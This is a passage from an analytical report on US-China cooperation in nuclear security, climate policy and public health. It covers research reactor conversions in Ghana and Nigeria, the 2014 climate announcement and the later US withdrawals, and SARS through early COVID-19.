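The exchange ended anyway. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to resume the exchange, but that General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the weapons programme, required a letter stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, tried several times in 2005 and 2006, but could get agreement in Washington only to the word "legal", not to "beneficial".

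Qian's condition was partly about honour. Chinese media had widely reported the American accusations, and many Chinese people concluded that the pioneers of their country's bomb had stolen it. Some of those scientists found that even their family and friends seemed to believe this. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not write the letter either.

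The laboratories had no agreed procedure for dealing with an accusation, unlike the parties to the ozone treaty after the CFC-11 breach. The alleged offence was also harder to correct, because a government can close a foam factory but is unlikely to admit espionage. Meanwhile, China's weapons institutes continued to work with Russia's, mainly on science relevant to weapons. Hecker found few references in Russian sources to joint work on security.

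### Persuading Chinese specialists of the danger

American officials made more progress with China's civilian institutes. In January 2004 the US energy secretary signed an agreement to cooperate with China against nuclear terrorism. China had therefore officially recognised the threat before many of its own specialists believed in it. When Hecker raised the subject with Chinese colleagues that year, they told him that it was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and a series of workshops to change their minds.

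In time for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the US and Chinese governments improved the protection of 11 facilities with radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. China would have wanted much of this for its own sake, since an attack on the Games would have been a disaster at home.

Unofficial contacts also replaced some of the cooperation that ended after the Cox Report. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005, and as a professor he could discuss nuclear terrorism with some of the Chinese weapons scientists who could no longer work with his old laboratory. China restricted its specialists' foreign travel after 2013, so the two sides met mostly at Stanford's centre in Beijing until the pandemic interrupted the work.

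### The four summits and the Beijing centre

Obama convened the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010, and leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. They negotiated no treaty. Instead, governments announced voluntary steps, alone or in groups, and called the group pledges "gift baskets". China joined none until 2016, when it joined six, according to *China Makes Significant Nuclear Security Pledges at 2016 Summit*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. China also agreed to let international experts periodically review its security procedures. This was a step towards independent verification, although such reviews take place at the host's invitation.

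The largest joint project was a training centre, the Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in a Beijing suburb. The two governments proposed it at the first summit, signed an agreement in 2011 and opened it on March 18, 2016. They financed and built it jointly, according to *China, US vows to boost nuclear security cooperation* (2016) in the state newspaper China Daily. The centre trains the people who guard and account for material at Chinese nuclear sites. It also offers courses to other countries in the region and demonstrates new equipment.

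Two weeks after the opening, Obama and Xi issued the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation* (White House, 2016) at the last summit. In it, they said they planned to hold an annual dialogue on nuclear security, whose first round had taken place in Stockholm that February, and promised separate discussions on nuclear smuggling. Officials held the first of these discussions in Beijing on October 25, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The First China-U.S. Counter Nuclear Smuggling Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2016).

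None of this reopened China's weapons complex to the Americans. The two countries had made great progress in every area except the military sector, which the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* says "arguably matters most". Hecker believes that better practices spread from the civilian institute to the weapons sites, but he admits that the Americans are not sure how far, because they lost direct contact in 1999.

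### Converting the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

China designed the Miniature Neutron Source Reactor, a small research reactor that universities and institutes use for training and experiments. It built nine, four at home and one each in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria, according to *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, an article from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The original core contained about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is of no practical use for a bomb.

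Converting a reactor means replacing its core with a less enriched one that works about as well. Nigeria's new fuel, for example, is 13 percent enriched, so it takes almost 7 kilograms of uranium to supply the 900 grams of uranium-235 that one kilogram of the old uranium contained. The extra uranium has to fit into a very compact reactor. In 2006 the IAEA began a research project on whether conversion was feasible, and China converted the first reactor, the prototype near Beijing, in March 2016.

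| | Ghana | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor began operating | December 1994 | 2004 |
| Old core removed | August 2016 | October 2018 |
| New core installed | July 2017 | November 2018 |
| Old fuel left the country | August 28, 2017 | December 4, 2018 |
| Weapons-grade uranium returned to China | about 1 kg | just over 1 kg |

In Ghana, China supplied the engineering and took back the fuel. Experts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration helped check that the conversion was feasible and safe, and joined IAEA inspectors in watching the old core go into its cask (NNSA, 2017). The IAEA also reviewed safety at the site and trained Ghana's regulators. Ghanaian engineers built a full-scale model of the reactor on which operators from other countries could practise. The project cost more than $20 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

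The removal in Nigeria was more dangerous. Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material out of* (2019) recounts how American, British, Norwegian and Chinese experts were waiting in Ghana on October 20, 2018, when violence killed dozens of people in Kaduna state, where the reactor stands. The governor imposed a curfew. American diplomats and Nigerian officials obtained an exemption two days later, but the team had only 24 hours for a job that usually takes days. A Russian cargo plane brought the experts and a 30-ton container early on October 23. They built a platform over the six-metre pool, lowered a cask with a grapple, lifted out the core and sealed it in the container. The Nigerian army guarded the site until the uranium left for China six weeks later.

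The removal cost about $5.5 million, of which the United States paid $4.3 million, Britain $900,000 and Norway $290,000. China contributed no money, but it had made the replacement fuel and accepted the old core. The Americans did not know what China would do with the core, but another kilogram of material made no difference to a country that already had nuclear weapons. A terrorist group could have used the material in a dirty bomb or added it to material from elsewhere.

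Both removals took place under Trump, so the work outlasted the president who had agreed to it. It also continued despite tension between the governments. Hours before the Nigerian operation was due to start, Trump told reporters that he would build up the American arsenal and named China among the countries he was threatening. When the uranium landed in China on December 6, the two countries were in a trade dispute and Canada had just arrested a Chinese technology executive. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, told Defense News that engineers and laboratories had generally kept working well together when political relations were poor.

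The achievement was nevertheless small. By August 2017 the United States had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 6,275 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium worldwide, and Ghana and Nigeria together accounted for about two kilograms. They were also relatively easy cases, with willing governments. According to *Little-Known Success Story*, from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, four of the reactors still awaited conversion in June 2020. Three were in Iran, Pakistan and Syria. The fourth was at Shenzhen University in China, and China had promised in 2016 to convert it with American help.

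### After the summits

Congress has made further work harder without banning it. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may commit threat-reduction money to projects in China only in half-yearly instalments, and must report to Congress at least 15 days before each one. Officials must also state whether China has taken major steps against Li Fangwei, a businessman whom Washington accuses of spreading weapons technology, as PolicyRisk's *Limitation on Availability of Funds for Cooperative Threat Reduction Activities* explains.

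*Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose 2024) described a provision to bar Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the US nuclear weapons laboratories from April 15, 2025. Biden signed the bill in December 2024. Congress also cut the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) non-proliferation budget by 7.2 percent for the 2025 fiscal year. Analysts expected the cut to affect reactor conversion, among other programmes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget*.

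Official arms-control talks were more fragile than the reactor work. The two governments held a round in November 2023, but in July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The same kind of issue linkage had stopped the climate talks in 2022. Biden and Xi still agreed in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control, as Sun (2026) recalls in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*.

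By July 2026, Hecker considered military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent". This is in small part because the earlier cooperation succeeded. China now has a modern regulator and its own training centre, so it needs less American help. But the cooperation never returned to the weapons complex, where China has more to guard every year. The US government expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030.

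## Climate: the 2014 joint announcement and what followed

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is harder than guarding uranium. Most emissions come from burning the coal, oil and gas that run an economy, so cuts require more from voters and factories. Countries also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. The United States and China are the two largest emitters, and for almost twenty years they disagreed over which countries had to act.

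### Why the Kyoto Protocol blocked agreement

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the founding treaty, divided countries into developed and developing but set no specific emissions limits for either group. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits, with dates and strict reporting rules, but only for developed countries. Todd Stern, who worked on Kyoto in the Clinton White House and later became Obama's climate envoy, calls this division a "firewall" in the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019). The Montreal Protocol had only delayed developing countries' obligations, but under Kyoto China might never have had to accept a limit.

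In the summer of 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations had finished, the Senate passed a resolution against any agreement that would hurt the American economy or exempt some countries. Ratification needed 67 votes, and Stern recalls that even Democrats who wanted action found the firewall hard to defend. George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto process within three months of taking office. China replied that the West had caused most of the warming over two centuries, and that the average Chinese person still emitted far less than the average American. Each government had a respectable reason to wait for the other, and Kyoto ended up covering only about a quarter of the world's emissions.

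Governments tried again at Copenhagen in December 2009. Developing countries refused legally binding targets, and the United States refused them unless China accepted them too, so the Danish hosts proposed political commitments instead. On the last day Obama walked unannounced into a meeting of the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. China had previously been willing only to announce its pledge at home. In about an hour he got it to agree to submit the pledge to the UN and accept some international review of its reports. The full conference declined to adopt the resulting accord and instead "took note" of it.

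### The secret talks of 2014

In January 2014, a few months after Obama and Xi had reached their understanding on HFCs, Secretary of State John Kerry asked Stern what to do next. Someone on Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the coming Paris conference together. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, which usually sided with the developing countries, would want to appear beside the United States. He proposed it to his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, in February, and Kerry raised it with Xi Jinping in Beijing. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (United States and China, 2014), the two governments publicly agreed only to share information about their post-2020 plans.

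The journalist Jeff Goodell, in *How a deal was sealed*, reconstructs what followed. John Podesta, Obama's main climate adviser, found the Chinese leaders interested but not eager, and Obama wrote to Xi in March. In June the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would cut power plant emissions by 30 percent by 2030. Congress was not going to pass a climate law, so this plan was the best evidence the Americans had that they could keep a promise. That summer, Chinese officials told the Americans that a deal might be possible, but not before 2015.

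Obama sent a second letter in early September. Later that month Xi stayed away from a UN climate summit in New York, which some outsiders took as a bad sign. Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli went in his place and told Obama privately that Xi had decided to go ahead.

China produced its figures only in the last week of October. The Americans wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but the Chinese negotiators said that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, had already approved that date. Podesta and Stern feared that critics would accuse them of allowing China's emissions to rise for sixteen more years. They knew that China had an internal goal of getting 20 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and they pressed China to include it. The Chinese hesitated to publish the goal, and wanted wording about the different duties of rich and poor countries that the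 Americans could not accept.

The two sides settled both points the day before the Beijing summit began. China agreed to publish the goal and to try to peak its emissions early. The Americans accepted the old formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities", followed by the words "in light of different national circumstances". Since circumstances change, the added words left room for China to take on more as it grew richer, which the Kyoto Protocol had not. Nothing had leaked in nine months, so until almost the end either side could have walked away without a public failure.

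### The pledges

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (United States and China, 2014), dated November 12, calls climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity". The United States said it intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level in 2025, and to make best efforts to reach 28 percent. China said it intended to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, and to make best efforts to peak early. It also intended to raise the non-fossil share of its primary energy, which includes fuel for vehicles and factories as well as power stations, to around 20 percent by 2030.

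Neither pledge was legally binding. The American pledge covered greenhouse gases in general and set an emissions level for a given year. China's covered only carbon dioxide and set a date for emissions to peak, but no level for the peak or rate of decline afterwards.

The pledges were a joint statement, the lowest of the four levels of cooperation. The presidents also agreed on some joint operations. They extended the mandate of the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center to 2020. The center worked on efficient buildings, clean vehicles and cleaner coal. They also promised that the two countries would contribute equally to a project in China to store carbon dioxide underground.

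### How far the pledges went beyond existing policy

To meet the American target, emissions would have to fall by 2.3–2.8 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with an average of 1.2 percent a year between 2005 and 2020, according to the White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*. The World Resources Institute's *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement* points out that official projections from 2012 had the country missing even its earlier target for 2020. The administration expected to reach the new target through new regulations under existing law, without a new act of Congress, so a later president could undo much of what it did. David Victor, a political scientist, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

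China's pledge is harder to judge. Fortune (2014) reported that neither country had gone meaningfully beyond what it had already outlined at home. Ahead of the Paris conference, Oren Cass argued in *Testimony By Oren M. Cass to the Senate* that China had promised only what would happen anyway. He cited a 2011 study by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that had already projected a peak around 2030. China had also just revised its past coal consumption upwards by as much as 17 percent. Because the pledge set no limit on the height of the peak, China could start from the higher figure and still meet it. Defenders of the pledge, including C2ES in *US-China climate goals go well beyond business as usual*, replied that without new policies the peak would not come until 2040 or later.

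The forecasts differ because a peak depends on how fast the economy grows and how fast its carbon intensity falls, and nobody knew either in 2014. Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, so a country's emissions equal its output multiplied by its carbon intensity. If intensity falls by 3 percent a year while the economy grows by 7 percent, emissions still rise by almost 4 percent. They level off when growth slows to about 3 percent, even if intensity falls no faster than before. Policy that makes intensity fall faster brings the peak sooner.

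A month before the announcement, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2014). They used a model of the world economy in which taxes and limits raise the price of fossil fuels and so change what firms and households buy. *Carbon emissions in China* compared two levels of policy effort. "Continued effort" kept carbon intensity falling at roughly its existing rate, and even this eventually required a carbon tax. "Accelerated effort" added policies that Beijing had recently announced, including measures against coal. In the table, the dates for continued effort come from the World Resources Institute's *Stronger Commitments from China and US Are Breakthrough for International Climate Action*, and the level for accelerated effort comes from the 2016 journal version of Zhang and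 colleagues' paper.

| Projection | When China's emissions stop rising |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley study of 2011, cited by Cass | around 2030 |
| C2ES, business as usual | 2040 or later |
| Zhang and colleagues, continued effort | between 2030 and 2040, with no fall afterwards |
| Zhang and colleagues, accelerated effort | around 2030, at 10 billion tonnes a year |

If the model is right, the defenders were correct that a peak around 2030 required more than the old policies. But Beijing had begun announcing new policies in November 2013, three months before Stern approached Xie. The 20 percent goal also existed before the Americans asked for it. The talks seem to have persuaded China to publish its plans and to promise to try for an earlier peak, but there is little sign that they changed the plans.

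### From Beijing to Paris

The defenders' better argument is that the announcement influenced other countries. In the podcast *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern calls it the most important event in pushing the Paris Agreement forward, because it gave other governments confidence that a deal was possible. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that China's early pledge pressed other developing countries to present their own plans. Both sources had reason to praise the announcement, since Stern negotiated it and Podesta founded the think tank. Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian environment minister, had less reason to praise Washington, and he told Goodell that Obama and Xi had broken "the logjam of climate politics".

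Under the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015, every country, rich or poor, sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. This approach goes back to Copenhagen, but in 2014 Obama and Xi showed that the largest developing country would make such a pledge alongside the largest developed one. The two presidents reaffirmed their targets in September 2015, but their negotiators were still arguing two days before the Paris talks ended.

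Cass drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. He thought countries had settled for voluntary pledges because their interests were too far apart for a real agreement. He put the pledges' combined effect at 0.1–0.2°C less warming by 2100. An MIT estimate supports his figure, with 3.7°C of warming under the pledges instead of 3.9°C without them. The group Climate Interactive found that the pledges would reduce warming by a full degree, but its baseline scenario had higher emissions than almost any other in the literature.

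The lack of binding targets also let Obama join the Paris Agreement on his own authority, whereas the Kyoto Protocol could not get past the Senate. He and Xi formally brought their countries into the agreement together in September 2016, and it took effect that November.

### The American withdrawals

This speed delayed Trump's first withdrawal from the agreement. A country can give notice of withdrawal only three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and must then wait another year. Trump took office in January 2017 but could not withdraw the United States until November 4, 2020, near the end of his term. Biden rejoined on February 19, 2021, according to the 21st Century Chronicle. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three years had already passed, so only the one-year notice period remained. He gave notice within a week, and the second withdrawal took effect on January 27,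 2026, according to the United Nations treaty notice *United States of America* (2025).

The World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026) reports that on January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the Framework Convention itself and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The Senate had approved the convention in 1992 with almost no opposition. The United States gave formal notice of its withdrawal from the convention on February 27 and will remain a member until February 27, 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

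Cooperation on climate has therefore twice failed to survive a change of government. Recognition of the threat has not lasted either. Obama signed a statement that ranked climate change among the greatest threats to humanity, and twelve years later the United States is leaving both the main climate treaty and the panel that assesses the danger. Any argument that starts from a shared threat depends on both governments continuing to see it as a threat.

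### The channels China closed in August 2022

Cooperation had also broken down in a crisis under Biden, even though he wanted it. On August 5, 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2022), part of the US Air Force's university, translated them in full.

- China cancelled a call between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.
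- It suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, on legal assistance in criminal cases, on transnational crime and on drug control, as well as the talks on climate change.

Godek and Elmgren propose the maritime agreement as a model for talks on AI. The climate talks were probably a convenient target because Biden's government valued them highly and China could keep building solar farms without them. When two countries share a danger, the one less eager to talk about it can gain leverage over the other.

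The two presidents agreed to reopen the climate talks that November, but the recovery was slow. CSIS, another Washington think tank, wrote in *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* that implementation of the 2021 Glasgow declaration had already "languished" because of the governments' wider disputes. Kerry, by then climate envoy, and Xie spent two years negotiating a successor. They met in Beijing in July 2023 and at Sunnylands, California, in early November, and published their statement on November 14, the day before Biden met Xi. In its first article, the United States and China (2023) committed to carrying out two joint statements from 2021, so part of the envoys' achievement was to renew existing promises. Trump returned to office fourteen months after the statement was published.

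The third test, a discovered breach, hardly applies to the 2014 pledges. They were statements of intent, and the two governments set up no procedure for holding each other accountable if one fell short.

### What emissions and investment did

Simon (2026) reports in *China and the U.S. are still the biggest polluters* that the United States missed its target for 2025 and that its emissions rose that year. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects a fall of 1.3 percent this year, mainly because coal use has dropped back after cold weather and expensive gas pushed it up in 2025. We therefore can't infer much about policy from either change, though policy should matter more over a longer period. Hirji, Roston and Pike (2026), in *Trump's Climate Rollbacks Will Keep US Emissions Higher for Longer*, link the new course of American energy use to the broad repeal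 of federal greenhouse-gas rules since January 2025.

China's record is mixed. Its carbon intensity fell by only 7.9 percent between 2020 and 2024, far behind its target of an 18 percent cut by 2025, according to Dialogue Earth. Its emissions grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year over the same period, which included most of Biden's term and the Sunnylands statement.

China's CO2 emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024, according to *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 they were 3.1 percent lower than a year earlier. Solar, wind and nuclear plants generated 110 terawatt-hours more than in the same quarter of 2025, an increase more than twice the growth in electricity demand. In September, electric vehicles made up 67 percent of passenger car sales. China is still building coal plants at close to a record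 rate, though the average plant runs for fewer hours.

It is too early to say that China's emissions have peaked. The conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz this year and made oil scarce. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a projected 4.6 percent fall in China's emissions from oil. The Global Carbon Project expects China's total emissions to fall by 0.9 percent, while those from coal rise slightly. If oil becomes cheap again, some of the decline may reverse.

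If China's emissions peaked now, the peak would come well before 2030, but at a high level. China emits about 12.2 billion tonnes from fossil sources, 32 percent of the world's 38.2 billion. Zhang and colleagues' accelerated scenario levelled off at 10 billion. The Global Carbon Project's figure also counts cement, which may explain part of the gap. The 2014 pledge did not say how high the peak could be, and Cass was right that this mattered.

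China now accounts for more than 30 percent of the world's investment in clean energy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It also accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable power and electric vehicles. In its latest pledge under the Paris Agreement, China promised for the first time to reduce its emissions, by 7–10 percent from their peak by 2035. The council considers this too little to keep warming below 1.5°C.

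### National effort without cooperation

China's emissions have not followed the state of its relations with Washington. They grew while Kerry and Xie were negotiating, stopped growing in early 2024, when Biden was still in office, and did not start rising again after Trump gave notice of leaving the Paris Agreement. Cleaner air and a large clean-technology industry gave Beijing domestic reasons to act, so China's progress is poor evidence that bilateral cooperation works. The 2014 announcement may have helped China's domestic climate policy a little, since Podesta expected China to write its pledge into law, but the main policies did not depend on it.

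The United States missed its target and left the agreement, while China may have stopped its emissions rising several years early. American sceptics had expected China to be the one that failed to deliver. The R Street Institute's *The Global Climate Movement’s Real Elephant in the Room* likens China's side of the bargain to a promise to pay on Tuesday for a hamburger today. The sceptics can reply that an early peak shows how undemanding China's pledge was, and they have a fair case.

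The Paris Agreement brought nearly every government into a single system, which the Kyoto Protocol never did, and the other members have kept it going through two American withdrawals. But it does little to discourage a country from leaving, because it has no trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's. The United States lost no export market by withdrawing.

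## Public health from SARS to COVID-19

China could build solar farms whether or not it was talking to Washington, but governments depend more on each other in an epidemic, because the country where a disease first appears learns of it first and has to decide whom to tell. China faced this decision over SARS in 2003, a new bird flu in 2013 and COVID-19 in 2020, and was prompt and open only about the bird flu.

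### SARS and the reforms that followed

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in mid-November 2002. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang reconstructs the official response in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). On January 27, 2003, investigators sent the province a report marked "top secret", but for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The health bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most staff were away for Chinese New Year. By law, an infectious disease was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, so a doctor who warned the public risked punishment.

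Residents of Guangzhou, the provincial capital, learned of a "deadly flu" from text messages on February 8. Three days later officials admitted to 305 cases, but the city government said the illness was under control. On February 23 the province's propaganda bureau halted news reports about it. The national legislature was due to install a new government in March, which gave officials another reason to stay silent. "Beijing lost the entire month of March", the head of the World Health Organization's office there said, according to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. By then the disease had spread abroad. *从“非典”到 2019 新型冠状病毒*, the Chinese version of Bouey's (2020) testimony to Congress, describes how a doctor from Guangdong infected 12 people at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to five countries.

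Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, ended the concealment. He wrote to two television stations to accuse the health minister of lying, and *Time* magazine published his account on April 9. On April 17 the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases. Three days later they dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 407, according to Bouey. SARS infected 8,096 people worldwide and killed 774, including 349 in mainland China.

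The government then invested 6.8 billion yuan ($850 million) in a network of disease control centres. Until the mid-1980s, counties had reported cases by post through each level of government, which took 30 to 40 days, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Computers later made reporting faster, but reports still passed through each level. From January 2004, health facilities could report individual cases online. *Beyond pilotitis* describes a system intended to collect reports of 37 diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis. A separate system was meant to detect pneumonia of unknown cause, but it recorded only 1,016 cases in nine years.

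Officials gave up secrecy more slowly. On the day in May 2003 that the premier released new rules on openness, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about SARS could go to prison for up to five years. The following January, officials detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had first reported new SARS cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*. Huang predicted that without fundamental political change, officials would probably cover up an outbreak again.

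### What the two disease agencies built

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) signed its first influenza agreements with Chinese scientists in 1989. SARS led to much more cooperation. In October 2003 the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, visited Beijing, agreed on a multi-year partnership and created a post for a health attaché at the American embassy. The two governments added a cooperative agreement on influenza in 2004 and a programme on emerging infections in 2005.

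The closest contact came through training field epidemiologists, who travel to an outbreak, find out who is ill and work out how they caught the disease. From 2001 the CDC paid for an American adviser to the training programme, who worked inside China's disease control agency, the China CDC. In 2007 the adviser, Robert Fontaine, received China's highest honour for foreigners who contribute to public health, for helping to investigate clusters of unexplained pneumonia. Between November 2008 and February 2009 the two agencies tested a pneumonia surveillance system at three sites. One site, according to *ASM LabCap's contributions to disease surveillance and the International Health Regulations (2005)*, was in Hubei, the province where COVID-19 later appeared.

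The influenza work is the best documented. Shu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration*, report that 15 Chinese specialists trained at the CDC in Atlanta between 2004 and 2014. China's influenza centre then gave hands-on training to 450 laboratory specialists, with American support. Its network grew from 8 laboratories in 2000 to 408 in 2014. China paid for most of the expansion, including $46 million in 2009, while the Americans concentrated on training and quality checks. Staff of the two agencies wrote this account of their own work, but the WHO also valued the Chinese centre, making it one of the six influenza centres it relies on worldwide in 2010.

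### Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic began in North America, so this time the United States had the information that other countries needed. The CDC gave China's influenza centre the virus's genetic sequence, which the centre used to develop test kits quickly, and the directors and experts of the two agencies held regular conference calls. China became the first country to mass-produce a vaccine, and it gave test kits to 13 other countries.

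H7N9, a bird flu that infected people in eastern China in 2013, was a harder test. China reported the first human case to the WHO on March 31, within a week of its influenza centre receiving the specimen. It published the complete genomes after only three cases and sent the virus to laboratories abroad. Foreign experts, including Americans, joined a mission to Beijing and Shanghai from April 18 to 24, and two CDC epidemiologists helped Chinese colleagues analyse data and design studies.

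The joint work also helped show how widely the virus had spread. By April 28 China had confirmed 125 infections and 24 deaths, but many milder infections might have gone unnoticed, which would make the virus more common and less deadly than it looked. *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China* (Xu, Havers and colleagues, 2013) reported tests on 20,739 specimens from patients with flu-like symptoms in the affected provinces. Only six were positive, so the virus was probably not spreading widely among people with ordinary flu symptoms.

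Jones treats SARS as an early sign that health cooperation might fail when an outbreak starts in China. H7N9 also started there, and cooperation succeeded, but it was an easier case. The virus rarely passed from person to person, so other countries had little reason to shut out Chinese travellers, and Beijing risked less by being open.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 began in West Africa, and neither government had anything to hide. China sent about 1,200 medical workers and opened a 100-bed treatment unit in Sierra Leone, while the United States gave more than $1 billion. American and Chinese teams worked together in some places, but the two countries mostly ran separate operations.

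### The drawdown before COVID-19

*Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) gives a breakdown of the CDC's staff in China, which the agency provided to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Biden Exaggerates CDC Cuts in China* gives the totals from the same source.

| CDC staff in China | 2017 | By March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 44 | 14 |
| Outbreak detection, Americans | 4 | 0 |
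| Outbreak detection, Chinese employees | 10 | 5 |
| HIV/AIDS, all staff | 11 | 0 |

Greenberg gives a slightly higher total, 47, and dates it to March 2019. If that date is right, most of the reduction came in the nine months before the outbreak. Most of those who left were Chinese employees, some of them medical experts who had stayed longer than the Americans and knew the country better.

Linda Quick, the American adviser inside the China CDC, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September. The National Science Foundation had already closed its Beijing office in 2018, along with all its other foreign offices, and the US Agency for International Development closed its Beijing office in 2019, according to *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*, a Reuters report published by The Business Standard.

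Money was one reason for the cuts. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to improve the detection of outbreaks abroad, and that money ran out in 2019. In January 2018 the agency told staff that it would reduce the programme to ten countries, not including China. The CDC also said that China had become good enough at training its own epidemiologists. That argument was reasonable, and American health officials had disagreed for years about whether China should pay for the programme itself.

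Politics was another reason. An American official told Reuters that the White House considered the relationship "one-sided" and of no use to the United States, and pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China. When Terry Branstad, the American ambassador, defended the work, an administration official told him to "get with the program". Working in China had also become harder. From January 2017, a new law required foreign researchers to find a Chinese partner organisation, which had to report on them to the security authorities. The US Agency for International Development said its access to Chinese officials had fallen sharply.

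People who knew the training programme disagree about whether the cuts mattered. Bao-Ping Zhu, who held the adviser's post from 2007 to 2011, told Reuters that governments "could have moved much faster" if someone had been there, according to Dawn's *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. Scott McNabb, a CDC epidemiologist for 20 years, thought an adviser would probably have made little difference because the Chinese government was suppressing the information. The CDC denied that the loss of the post had delayed its knowledge of the outbreak. Judging between these views requires knowing what information the US government lacked in January 2020, and when.

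### January and February 2020

On December 30, 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia, and the notices leaked online within minutes. The next day, a user of ProMED, a US-based website for outbreak reports, posted a translated news story about them. WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO of a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO formally asked China to verify the outbreak on January 1, and Beijing says it began giving regular updates on January 3.

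The US and Chinese CDCs were in touch almost at once. Robert Redfield, the US director, later testified that his staff had spoken with their Chinese colleagues by January 2 and that he had spoken with George Gao, the head of the China CDC, on January 3. Redfield wrote to Gao on January 6 offering experts in laboratory work and epidemiology, according to records published by American Oversight. In a call on January 8, Gao became emotional after acknowledging that the virus was probably contagious among people, according to The Japan Times (2020), which cites two people familiar with Redfield's account.

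If this is accurate, Redfield heard the most important fact about the virus twelve days before China announced it, which weakens Zhu's case. The CDC also knew about the cluster on December 31, so an adviser could have brought the first warning forward only slightly. She might still have helped a good deal between January 3 and January 20, when official experts were telling the public that there was little or no spread between people. Her former trainees would have been natural choices to send to Wuhan, and they could have told her how many patients had never been near the market where many of the early patients worked. But police had already reprimanded a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his former classmates, so the trainees might have been afraid to talk.

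Laboratories need a virus's genetic sequence to design a test for it. Several Chinese groups had this virus's sequence early, before they could release it.

| Group | Date it sequenced the virus |
|---|---|
| BGI Genomics, a company | December 26 |
| Wuhan Institute of Virology | January 2 |
| China CDC | January 3 in its experts' account, January 7 in the government's |
| Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai | January 5 |

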